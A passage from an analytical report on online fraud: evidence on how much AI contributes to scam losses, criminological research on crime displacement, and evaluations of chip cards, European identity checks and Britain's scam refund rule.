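The bigger problem is that Chainalysis puts an operation in the AI group only if it can trace a payment for face-swapping software, deepfake tools or a language model, often to a seller on the messaging app Telegram. Large operations are more likely to be included because they have more money for such tools and make more payments that might reveal a purchase. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a bank card ends up in the other group, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But the effect of size, which makes the gap look larger, is probably much stronger.

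The same testimony gives good reason to think so. It reports that scams using phishing kits (ready-made packages of fake websites) were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary scams, and that scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. These ratios don't show how much the tools would raise a given fraudster's income, because the serious operations that buy kits, accounts and AI earn more anyway.

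The median AI-linked operation also took in about nine times as much per day as the median for the others ($4,838 against $518). The AI-linked operations received about nine times as many transfers a day (35.1 against 3.89), so the amount per transfer was about the same in both groups. Burns Koven infers that AI helps scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The first inference is plausible. But we would expect similar amounts per transfer if the groups differed mainly in size, and this similarity doesn't support the idea that AI gets more money out of each victim.

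### What forum users do with AI

Fraudsters' discussions among themselves can show methods that victims see little of. Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, analysed only a small part of their archive, which holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by telling a chatbot what to build) and kept discussions started since ChatGPT's release. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

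Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI. Those topics never had more than 100 new threads a month. The true number must be higher, because the software failed to sort 43.7% of the threads in six boards devoted to AI.

The team also read 3,203 threads closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had labelled as about AI coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. About a fifth of the threads the model picked were unrelated to AI coding, and the model was almost always wrong about details, such as whether AI had helped someone past an obstacle. Its results also made AI coding seem far more common than it was in the random sample.

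Even the "Dark AI" chatbots that sellers advertised from 2023, supposedly adapted for crime, did little for novices. Forum users asked for free copies and speculated about what the chatbots could do, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. The apparent makers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Experienced programmers did save time with ordinary chatbots, mostly on routine code.

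The schemes where AI caught on earned very little per attempt. People filled websites with generated text to collect advertising money, or sold generated e-books. Some used cloned voices and altered photos in romance scams or in paid erotic chats with women who didn't exist. A typical scheme might bring in a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. Website owners rewrote the text so Google wouldn't demote it, and people running fake accounts posted slowly to avoid bans.

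Several of these markets were already crowded. From 2024, website owners complained that their income was falling as people used chatbots and Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. Many responded by generating more pages, which made the crowding worse. On romance scams, forum users believed that some potential victims now talked to chatbots for company and that others had become wary of anything that seemed automated.

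Some people therefore went back to working by hand. In one exchange, a forum user advised someone working with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. This is a small sign that customers will pay for a genuine person, but it comes from people selling erotic chat and rests on their impressions rather than measurements.

The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. Since January, using Claude for programming had become normal on the forums, as it had in lawful software work. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. It was common for someone to announce a finished AI project and then find no way to make money from it. Users also talked much more about phone farms, which are racks of real phones that make fake accounts look genuine. One would expect fraudsters to put their effort into accounts if writing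 is cheap and accounts are expensive.

Freelance programming work was declining at the same time. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud, and that this may turn out to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime. Becker's model would also predict a shift into fraud when lawful work pays less.

The data leave out closed and invitation-only groups, so they are better evidence about small-time offenders than about organised gangs. The team found almost nothing about successful deepfake calls to companies, and suspected only more professional groups were making them.

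Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI tools had been very useful to criminals, a trade in them would have appeared on the forums. But Chainalysis has traced payments to sellers of face-swapping software on Telegram, so a trade exists elsewhere. The call centres and scam compounds that take the largest sums don't need advice from forums.

### Other reasons for the rise

**Cryptocurrency**, which moves money across borders in moments, helps to explain why losses are so large, but not why they grew so much in 2025. Complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion that year, or 54% of all losses reported to the FBI. These losses grew by 22%, while other losses grew by about 30%. At least 74% of the losses in complaints that mention AI also involved cryptocurrency.

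Scam compounds explain more of the increase in reported losses. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to them, and losses to that fraud rose by 25% to $7.2 billion. That rise is about a third of the whole increase. A compound can grow by holding more people, without any new software.

There is also evidence that people still do much of this work. According to Burns Koven, since about 2022 the money flowing into romance-baiting scams has dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. Software would not stop for the holiday, but the drop could also come from money launderers taking the week off.

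**Instant payments** give banks less time to stop a transfer. They are unlikely to explain a sudden rise in fraud in Britain, which has had them since 2008. The FTC totals don't show whether they explain a rise in the United States. Bank payments were the largest channel by losses, ahead of cryptocurrency, but that category doesn't separate instant transfers from ordinary ones.

**Better reporting** could account for much of the increase in reported fraud, because so few victims complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of American consumer organisation. If that share rose to 6%, complaints would increase by a quarter even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. The FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported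 amount.

Some losses also get counted more than once. The FBI's $1.4 billion figure for recovery scams, in which someone offers to get stolen money back for a fee, may include what victims lost in the original scam.

Still, more reporting probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The FTC says its total is growing largely because more people are reporting losses of $100,000 or more. A greater general willingness to report would probably have added mostly small losses. According to an earlier FTC release, the number of reports barely changed between 2023 and 2024, while the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Fraudsters may have become more convincing, or people who spotted a scam in time may have become less likely to report it.

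The compounds use chatbots every day, so AI may be partly responsible for some of the growth that seems to have other causes. Still, the evidence shows that 2025 losses could have risen about as much as they did with only a small contribution from AI.

### How to isolate AI's effect

A useful test would compare places where AI changed the cost of fraud a lot with places where it changed little. One candidate is the language barrier, which used to protect Estonia but not Ireland. So one could measure

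(change in losses per person in Estonia) − (change in losses per person in Ireland)

over the years when chatbots became fluent in Estonian. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as the spread of cryptocurrency, would cancel out. If losses rose by 60% in one and 25% in the other, to use invented figures, the difference of 35 percentage points would be an estimate of what the language barrier had been worth. It would only be reliable if banks in the two countries hadn't changed their defences in different ways, so a good study would use many countries.

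Chainalysis could run a better test on data it already has. Blockchains, the public ledgers of cryptocurrency payments, show when each payment was made, so it could compare an operation's earnings before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. It could then check the change against similar-sized operations that bought AI later. This would remove much of the distortion from large gangs buying more of everything, though a gang might buy AI just when it was about to expand anyway.

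The number of failed attempts is also missing, and banks and phone companies would have to supply it. With counts of both attempts and victims, researchers could track the conversion rate (the share of attempts that succeed) over time. If AI mainly makes attempts cheaper, attempts should rise and the conversion rate should fall. If AI persuades people better than human scammers do, the conversion rate should hold steady or rise even as attempts multiply. Loss totals don't show which is happening, and the two cases call for different defences.

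Chainalysis could also publish the size of the holiday dip for each year. If the dip shrank while annual takings held steady, software would probably be handling more of the conversations with victims.

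## When one opportunity for crime is closed, how much of it moves?

When a bank, a website or a police force closes off one kind of fraud, fraudsters can give up, work around the obstacle or try something else. Criminologists have studied this choice for decades, mostly among burglars, drug dealers and other street offenders, and have usually found that less crime moves than people expect. Online fraud may be different, because a fraudster can change victims, stories or countries without having to travel.

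### Six kinds of displacement

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five things that offenders can change when a measure gets in their way: the place, time, target, method and type of offence. Other criminologists add a sixth kind of displacement, in which new offenders replace old ones.

| What changes | An example in fraud |
|---|---|
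| Place | A gang moves its call centre to a country where the police are less active |
| Time | Fraudsters phone at weekends because a bank has put more staff on its weekday checks |
| Target | Fraudsters stop calling pensioners, whose bank now delays large transfers, and call small firms |
| Method | A caller who used to pose as the tax office poses as the victim's bank |
| Offence | A gang gives up investment scams and buys goods with stolen card details |
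| Offender | Police arrest one gang, and another starts working on the same people |

Guerette doesn't count new offenders as displacement, because nobody has moved. The distinction makes no difference to victims, though, and the saturation model predicts that when one gang is gone, attempts pay better, so others join in.

People who watch the scam industry report several of these moves. Analysts cited in *China's cyberscam crackdown pushed syndicates to target Americans* (Quaggin, 2026) say that syndicates turned increasingly from Chinese victims to Americans after Beijing's 2023 crackdown. Some networks have also left Cambodia for Madagascar, according to *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown* (IANS, 2026). *Beyond the Prank* (2026) reports interviews with human scambaiters, who had seen fake computer-support callers change the software they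 use to control a victim's machine, and switch to warning that hackers had got into the victim's bank account. Scammers also watched the scambaiters' videos and adjusted. None of these accounts can show how much fraud moved, or whether it would have spread to new victims anyway.

*Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) separates displacement from adaptation, in which offenders learn about a measure and change their technique to keep committing the same crime. This distinction is hard to apply to fraud. A scammer who replaces one blocked program with another has adapted, while one who swaps a fake tax office for a fake bank has arguably changed method. In both cases the measure prevented less fraud than it seemed to.

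Displacement can still leave people better off if the new crimes do less harm than the ones they replace. Criminologists call this benign displacement, and they call it malign when the new crimes do more harm. Suppose a bank's checks stop 100 scams that would have taken £2,300 each, and the fraudsters commit 50 others instead. Compared with having no checks, victims lose £227,500 less if the new scams take £50 each, but £270,000 more if they take £10,000 each.

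### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This means changing the setting so that a crime becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks, cameras or street closures. Many evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Guerette's guide breaks down 572 of the observations by type:

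| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Almost half of the observations concern movement between places, the only type for which diffusion was more common than displacement. Among the other 300 observations, 28% showed displacement and 17% showed diffusion. These results are less reassuring for fraud, because an online fraudster is more likely to change the target, the story or the type of fraud than to move to a nearby area.

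Only 13 evaluations had enough data to compare any increase in crime elsewhere with the reduction at the targeted places. Where crime did move, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

The percentages are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the studies had weak designs. Crime in a neighbouring area rises and falls for many reasons, so some of both the 26% and the 27% must be due to chance.

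Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police operations, such as extra patrols and crackdowns. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011) reviews 44 studies of these operations. Displacement to nearby areas appeared in 39% of the studies and diffusion in 43%, although about half gave no result for diffusion, mostly because nobody had looked for it.

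Sixteen of the studies had crime counts from before and after for the treated area, its surroundings and a control area. The reviewers compared the changes in the treated area and its surroundings with the change in the control area. They expressed each comparison as an odds ratio, where a figure above 1 means that crime fell relative to the control. Some studies reported several results, so the reviewers did the calculation twice, using the most favourable result from each study and then the least favourable.

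| | Most favourable results | Least favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| Treated areas | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Surrounding areas | 1.14 | 1.04 |

An odds ratio of 1.39 means about 28% less crime than the control area's trend would predict, and 1.15 means about 13% less. The surrounding areas had between 4% and 12% less crime than expected, though the 4% drop could be due to chance. There was no sign that crime had moved there on average. However, only five of the 16 studies assigned areas to the police operation at random.

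Because offenders might travel further than the next street, a 2014 review looked at operations in medium-sized and large areas. It found 43 studies, none of them randomised. In the 20 with enough data, crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement of crime or diffusion of benefits. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 studies of policing in high-crime places, 27 of them randomised trials, and concludes that nearby areas are more likely to benefit than to suffer.

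This is good evidence that street crime rarely moves wholesale to the neighbouring area. The evidence is much weaker for crime that moves far away or takes another form. Most evaluations follow crime for less than two years, and Guerette notes that offenders may switch to offences that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. The reviews could therefore have missed displacement from street crime into fraud.

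### The displacement quotient

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares what happened next to a treated area with what happened inside it. Let A be the number of crimes in the treated area, B the number in its surroundings and C the number in a control area that the measure could not have affected. Then

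quotient = (change in B/C) / (change in A/C)

Dividing by C removes any trend that affects all three areas. The calculation only makes sense if A/C fell, because otherwise the measure prevented no crime that could have moved. A positive quotient means diffusion and a negative one means displacement. At −1 all the prevented crime has moved, and below −1 the measure has made things worse.

Suppose crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the treated area (A), rise from 100 to 150 in the surroundings (B), and stay at 200 in the control area (C). A/C falls from 1 to 0.5 and B/C rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the quotient is 0.25/−0.5, or −0.5. Half of the crime removed from the treated area moved to the surroundings, and the two areas together had 50 fewer crimes.

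Changes in the control area can greatly alter the quotient. If crimes there had risen from 200 to 240, the expected number in the surroundings without any displacement would be 120, so only 30 of the 150 would be extra. The expected number in the treated area would be 240, so its 100 crimes would be a reduction of 140. The quotient would be −30/140, or about −0.21. Reported fraud in the United States has been rising by a fifth or more a year, so simple before-and-after counts would make displacement there look larger than it is.

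Guerette gives a real example of diffusion from Lancashire in England, where police combined enforcement with better lighting, fencing and youth work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated area (A) | 207 | 110 |
| Surroundings (B) | 178 | 157 |
| Control area (C) | 308 | 318 |

A/C fell by 0.326 and B/C by 0.084, so the quotient is 0.26. (Guerette's guide gives 0.411, which doesn't follow from these counts.) For every four crimes the project prevented in the treated area, it prevented about one more outside, for a total of roughly 131 crimes, 104 inside and 27 outside.

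Online fraud has no obvious surrounding area and hardly any control area that displaced fraud cannot reach. Suppose 100 frauds move out of one country and spread evenly over 50 others of similar size. An analyst who uses one of the 50 as B and another as C will see two more frauds in each. B/C will not change, so the quotient will be zero even though all the fraud moved. The quotient also gives a £50 scam the same weight as a £10,000 one, so for fraud it would be better to use money lost than the number of cases.

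### Why displacement is usually partial

Offenders know how to commit only some crimes, and they prefer familiar places. Guerette explains that they need time to scout new places and learn new techniques, and that rival dealers or gangs may keep them out. Many offenders are also not very committed. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. When police and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women quit, because they had only been doing it for easy money.

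The most relevant case in Guerette's guide is from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud. There was no evidence that offenders had moved to other likely crimes. People who signed stolen cheques at shop counters may not have had another crime available that was nearly as easy.

The profit formula can include the cost of moving. Let F be what a fraudster has to spend once to switch, for example on finding new victims, learning a new story and opening accounts. If the fraudster expects to make n attempts before somebody blocks the new scam too, switching pays when

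n(qkV − c − R) > F

In the earlier example, the fraudster takes £2,300 per victim, keeps half of it and faces an expected penalty of 30p per attempt. If one person in 1,500 pays, an attempt that costs 20p makes a profit of about 27p. A switch that costs £5,000 then pays for itself after 18,750 attempts, and one that costs £500 after 1,875. But if each attempt costs £2, the alternative loses money and the fraudster has no reason to switch, however small F is.

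### Do online offenders move more?

The offenders who profit most from online crime are committed to it. According to Guerette, career criminals and people who commit crimes for money are the most likely to look for something else when a measure blocks them, and familiarity with other targets makes this easier. Scam syndicates have all three characteristics.

Offenders in other kinds of online crime can move quickly when a site closes. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) tracked trade on hidden websites that deal mostly in illegal goods. After a marketplace closed, total trade dropped only temporarily because users moved to other existing marketplaces, favouring the largest ones and those that shared the most users with the old site. The users who moved had traded more than those who didn't, so trade recovered even though some users left.

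Police have had a similar experience with booters, websites that knock other websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 of them. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied five months of internet traffic and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One of the booters was soon back at a new address. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that attacks also fell considerably after earlier takedowns, but often only briefly, and that customers moved to other booters.

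It also reports that targeted online advertisements, which cost only a few thousand pounds, did better for a while. They stopped the growth of attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Many booter customers are probably more like casual shoplifters than career criminals, which would explain why a mild measure worked on them. Such a warning would probably not deter a syndicate.

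Taiwan provides the closest thing to a test on fraud itself. In 2024 its regulators ordered large social media platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser, and threatened Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, with a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam advertisement. According to internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters (2025), verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in the rate of investment-scam advertisements over about a year, but it had also introduced other measures, such as an AI system to scan for them.

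The documents also show fraud moving to other countries. Advertisers on Meta can target several countries at once. When the rules stopped an unverified advertiser from reaching people in Taiwan, Meta's software showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere. A March 2025 document describes the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and adds that the harm would move too. Meta's staff concluded that verification would only move scams unless the company enforced it worldwide.

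In this case the platform's software moved the advertisements, so the fraudsters did not have to decide anything and F was zero. It is less clear how much of the harm moved. Meta recouped much of the lost revenue, but the same advertising spending may not produce as many victims in one country as in another. Meta disputes that it has tried to stall regulation and says that user reports of scams fell by half in a year.

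### Does AI make switching cheaper?

One reason to expect fraud to move when it is blocked is that AI lets scammers work in many languages. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes an Indian man, a Malayalam speaker, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed online as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. Records he smuggled out show that in one month he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey. He used software built on American AI models and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. If one of those countries blocked his messages, his employers could send more to the others without hiring anyone or learning anything new.

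AI can also weaken the other things that hold offenders back. A chatbot can write a script for an unfamiliar scam, so a fraudster's own knowledge matters less. Cheaper attempts also make more alternatives profitable, as in the example of the fraudster who switches if an attempt costs 20p but not if it costs £2. Other criminals often sell what AI can't supply. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the underground forum Dread, describes online crime as increasingly modular, with specialists providing different parts. It also cites earlier work that describes displacement as a particular risk when a measure changes offenders' behaviour but not their incentives.

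However, switching was already easy for many online offenders. Users of dark web marketplaces moved quickly years before chatbots could help them, and Meta's software would have rerouted the Taiwanese advertisements whether or not AI had written them. AI also does little to help with the parts of switching that remain hard, such as finding accounts and launderers for a new country.

Newcomers to a crowded scam market mostly take victims from other scammers. If cheap AI has already filled every kind of scam with attempts, gangs that a bank shuts out of one kind would add few victims to the total in another. AI could then reduce displacement in the long run, but only because the other scams would already have grown.

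In real markets, a gang that has already paid for a building and staff will carry on as long as its takings cover its running costs, even if a newcomer would stay away. Gangs that move to another scam may also be more persuasive than those already running it. And if closing one scam frees up mule accounts, launderers' fees may fall, which raises k for every other scam and makes more attempts worthwhile.

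AI probably makes fraud move faster and further, especially between languages. It is uncertain whether a larger share of fraud moves, because nobody has measured displacement in online fraud before and after chatbots became common. One worker's records show how many countries a scam centre can reach at once, but not how the centre responds when one of those countries blocks it.

### When displacement should be large

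Displacement should be largest when a measure covers one country or platform and leaves the rest of the operation intact, because the staff, scripts, accounts and advertising budget can then be used elsewhere and F is small. A measure that targets something many scams share, such as mule accounts, leaves the fraudster with less to move and may reduce other kinds of fraud too.

Displacement also depends on whether fraudsters have anywhere profitable to go. People in a country that fraudsters have rarely targeted, perhaps because of its language, are more attractive targets than people who have already received hundreds of scam messages. And n has to be large enough, so displacement should be greater where banks and police are slow to notice a new scam or don't share what they know.

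Finally, the offenders have to want to continue. Professionals with rent to pay and debts to launderers are more likely to move than beginners who tried a chatbot for a few weeks. One country's crackdown on a syndicate that already works in 17 countries meets all of these conditions, but a check that stops an amateur from selling furniture that doesn't exist on one website meets few of them. More of them are met if the next website lets the same person open an account in five minutes.

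## Did safer payments and refund rules reduce fraud or move it?

Payment systems offer some of the best chances to measure displacement in fraud, because changes take effect on known dates and banks count their losses before and after. The United States changed who pays for counterfeit card fraud in October 2015, Europe made banks check customers' identity more strictly from 2020, and Britain made banks refund most victims of authorised fraud from October 2024. Some kinds of fraud rose afterwards in all three places, but it is hard to tell whether they rose because others had fallen.

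### Chip cards in the United States

The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless for the next one. The chip does not stop a thief who has the real card, which is why many countries also ask for a PIN.

American card networks pushed shops and banks to adopt chips by changing who paid for fraud. From 1 October 2015, if a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card in a shop whose terminal couldn't read chips, the shop bore the loss. If both the shop and the bank that issued the card had chip technology, or neither did, the bank bore the loss. In 2015, fewer than 5% of in-person debit and credit card payments used chip technology in both the card and the terminal, and by 2022 almost 90% did.

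Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, calculated how debit card fraud changed. American debit payments run over two kinds of network. Signature-type networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, traditionally verified purchases by signature but dropped that requirement in 2018. PIN-type networks grew out of cash-machine systems and usually use a PIN. The table gives fraud in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so 9.0 means nine cents lost for every $100 spent in person.

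| | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit fraud, signature-type networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit fraud, PIN-type networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

Counterfeiting roughly halved on the PIN-type networks, but on the signature-type networks it dipped and then returned to its starting level. Hayashi's partial explanation is skimming, in which criminals hide a device in a cash machine or fuel pump to copy the stripe and record the PIN. This was still possible because chip cards also carried stripes. The criminals put the copied data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and when the terminal can't read the chip, it uses the stripe instead. In France and Australia, the counterfeit rate for all cards was around 0.1 in 2021.

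Fraud with lost and stolen cards also rose on signature-type networks, from 1.6 basis points to 4.5, as expected where no PIN is required. From 2017 to 2021, counterfeit fraud fell by 2.7 basis points on one kind of network and rose by 2.5 on the other, which has weaker checks. Thieves seem to have moved to the networks with weaker checks, but the rates are shares of different totals, so the two changes don't necessarily involve the same money.

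The new rule clearly changed who bore the losses. On signature-type networks in 2021, shops lost 7.9 basis points to in-person fraud, card issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. Issuers' loss rate had fallen since 2015 even though total in-person fraud had risen.

### Did chips push card fraud online?

Online card fraud rose in the United States and in many countries that had adopted chips earlier, and people in the payments industry often call this displacement. That is plausible, because a chip offers no protection when a shopper types a card number into a website. But online shopping was also growing fast, so online fraud would have grown even without chips. Separating the two effects would require many years of data on fraud per dollar spent online. Hayashi notes that the Federal Reserve's separate estimates for in-person and remote card fraud stop in 2016.

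The debit card figures limit how much counterfeit fraud could have moved online. By 2021, counterfeit fraud on signature-type networks was no lower than in 2015, so there was no lasting drop there for online fraud to replace. At most, the dip to 6.6 in 2017 could have sent some thieves online for a few years. However, counterfeiting might have climbed well above 9 without chips, in which case chips blocked opportunities that the table can't show. Counterfeiters also need a new source of stolen data to move online, because a copied stripe doesn't include the three-digit code printed on the back of the card, which many websites ask for.

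Chips therefore probably moved some fraud online in the early years, but they are a poor explanation for the long rise in online fraud. The debit figures leave out credit cards, where the shift may have been larger.

### Europe's identity checks

The European Union answered online fraud with a rule called strong customer authentication, which requires customers to give two independent proofs of identity when they make an electronic payment. These can be something only the customer knows, such as a password, something the customer has, such as a registered phone, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval code also has to be tied to the amount and the recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it for a different payment. Banks may skip the check for some low-risk payments, including many small ones.

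EBA (2025), a joint report with the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Payments that went through the check generally had less fraud than those that didn't, most clearly for cards. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require the check.

That ratio probably overstates how much fraud the rule prevented. A thief with a stolen European card number has an incentive to use it at a foreign website that doesn't ask for a second proof of identity. If some thieves did this, part of the gap is fraud that the rule pushed abroad. The comparison also mixes different kinds of shops and purchases.

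Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The EBA says that fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, but that value includes large transfers between companies, so the rate is a poor measure of a household's risk. Fraudulent credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another) rose 24% to €2.5 billion and fraudulent card payments rose 4% to €1.3 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report on payment fraud*. Fraud in which the payer was manipulated made up more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value, and its share rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025).

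National figures suggest that the rise continued. In Ireland, fraudulent payments grew by more than a quarter to €180 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). In Austria, losses were €50.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to provisional figures from the central bank, OeNB (2026). That was 12% more than a year earlier but well below the €70 million lost in the second half of 2025.

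### Why a second proof doesn't catch deception

Like a password, strong authentication can't stop authorised fraud, because a deceived customer is still the real customer.

Suppose thieves attempt one payment in 10,000 and deceived customers make another one in 10,000. Genuine customers pass the identity check 98% of the time, and thieves pass it 1% of the time. Thieves then make about one in 980,000 of the payments that go through. Deceived customers use their own phone and fingerprint, so they pass as often as other customers and their share stays at one in 10,000. A stricter check that thieves pass only 0.1% of the time would not reduce that share.

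To detect deception, a bank needs a signal that distinguishes deceived customers from others, such as an unusually large payment to a new recipient. Even tying the approval code to the recipient helps only customers who know the recipient is wrong. Someone who thinks an investment company has asked for the money will check the details carefully and still approve the payment to the fraudster's account.

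The check probably steered fraudsters towards deception, but something else probably made deception grow so quickly in 2024. In the profit formula, the check cut the conversion rate for fraud with stolen details and did not change the rate for authorised fraud, so a gang that can do both should do more of the second. But the requirement dates from 2020, and Europe's total fraud was almost flat from 2022 to 2023 before it jumped in 2024. A gang that the check shut out is unlikely to have waited four years to switch. Cheaper persuasion and the spread of instant transfers fit the timing better.

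### Britain's refund rule

Customers bear most of the losses from deception under the European rules, while Britain now puts most of them on banks. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers who fall for authorised push payment scams, normally within five business days. The firm that received the money must pay half of the refund. The limit is £85,000 a claim, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100.

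The firm can refuse a refund if the customer was careless, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. It can't refuse, or deduct the £100, if a vulnerability made the scam harder for the customer to resist. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities who pay by Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, or by CHAPS, which people use for large payments such as house purchases. It doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between two accounts at the same bank, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

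Britain already had a voluntary code, which covered about 90% of transactions by 2022. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of what their customers lost, while firms outside it refunded 17%. The code didn't make the receiving firm pay, so a bank with many mule accounts had little to lose from them.

Refunding a victim takes nothing from the fraudster. The sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund, and the payment industry paid the rest. If the rule reduces fraud, it is because firms that have to pay for scams try harder to stop them, which lowers the conversion rate or the share the fraudster keeps.

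### How the evaluators measured the effect

The Payment Systems Regulator hired a consultancy to test whether this happened, and the result is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The evaluators collected monthly data from 23 payment firms, interviewed 25 firms and other organisations, and surveyed more. They had no control group, because the rule applied to the whole market on the same day. So they compared the market with its own past:

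monthly losses = a + b₁ × (transition period) + b₂ × (after the rule) + adjustments for June, July, August and September + random error

The baseline, a, is the average month from April to December 2023. The transition runs from January to September 2024, when firms knew the final rules and were preparing for them. The adjustments account for the peak in British losses every summer. The main estimate, b₂, is the average change in monthly losses after the rule took effect. It was −£6.1 million, a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year.

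Other reasonable choices give similar answers. Shortening or lengthening the transition by three months gives a fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month, and leaving out the summer adjustments raises it to £7.7 million. The fall is far too large to be a chance difference between months. It is therefore fairly certain that recorded losses fell, but these estimates can't show why.

The number of scam payments also fell, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, or roughly 35,000 fewer scams a year at 1.7 payments per scam. The regulator, the PSR, said these reductions were "due to the policy". The evaluation more cautiously called the rule a key driver of the fall in value.

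### Was it the rule?

A law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer took effect in the same month as the refund rule. Britain also extended Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the name the payer typed, in October 2023 and October 2024. The largest banks had used the service since 2020, so most of its effect probably came earlier.

The best evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that fraud fell most at the firms that had the most to lose under the rule. Before it, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their total payments. The five worst cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in a programme led by its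 chief executive, and that its losses were about half of what it had forecast.

If fraud rates vary by chance, some of the firms that look worst in one period are having a bad spell and will improve without any new rule. Chance can hardly produce a 25-fold difference between firms, though, so it could explain only part of the pattern. The pattern could also come from fraudsters moving their mule accounts from the strictest firms to others, but they can't have moved all of the money that way, because the market's total fell.

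The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, but how much is unclear because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The evaluators think losses would have grown, partly because of AI, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million a year in losses. But consumers' losses had already slipped from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023, before the rule could have had much effect.

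### Why Britain's totals still rose

The evaluators say the 21% fall they found is consistent with the 19% rise in authorised losses that UK Finance reported for 2025. This could be true for two reasons.

One difference is that UK Finance's total of £576 million includes £116 million that went abroad or through systems other than Faster Payments, which the 21% figure leaves out. This doesn't explain much, because consumer losses over Faster Payments alone rose by 20%, from £384 million to £461 million.

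The other, far more important reason is that UK Finance counts a scam in the year when the bank closes the claim, while the evaluators count it in the month when the victim paid. If someone sends savings to a fake fund in March 2024, realises in August 2025 and gets a decision in September, UK Finance records a 2025 loss, but the evaluators count it as a loss from before the refund rule. Such delays are common. A company that handles claims for victims found that people took as long as 18 months, on average, to report an investment scam. Frontier Economics estimates that scams that took place in 2025 caused only about £350 million of losses over Faster Payments, compared with the £461 million in claims that banks closed.

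Counting scams by payment date misses recent ones that victims haven't yet noticed. To make the periods comparable, the evaluators counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which made up 80% of the value of scams in 2023. They then assumed that the 20% reported later had fallen by the same proportion, which raises the estimate from £73 million to £91 million (73 divided by 0.8).

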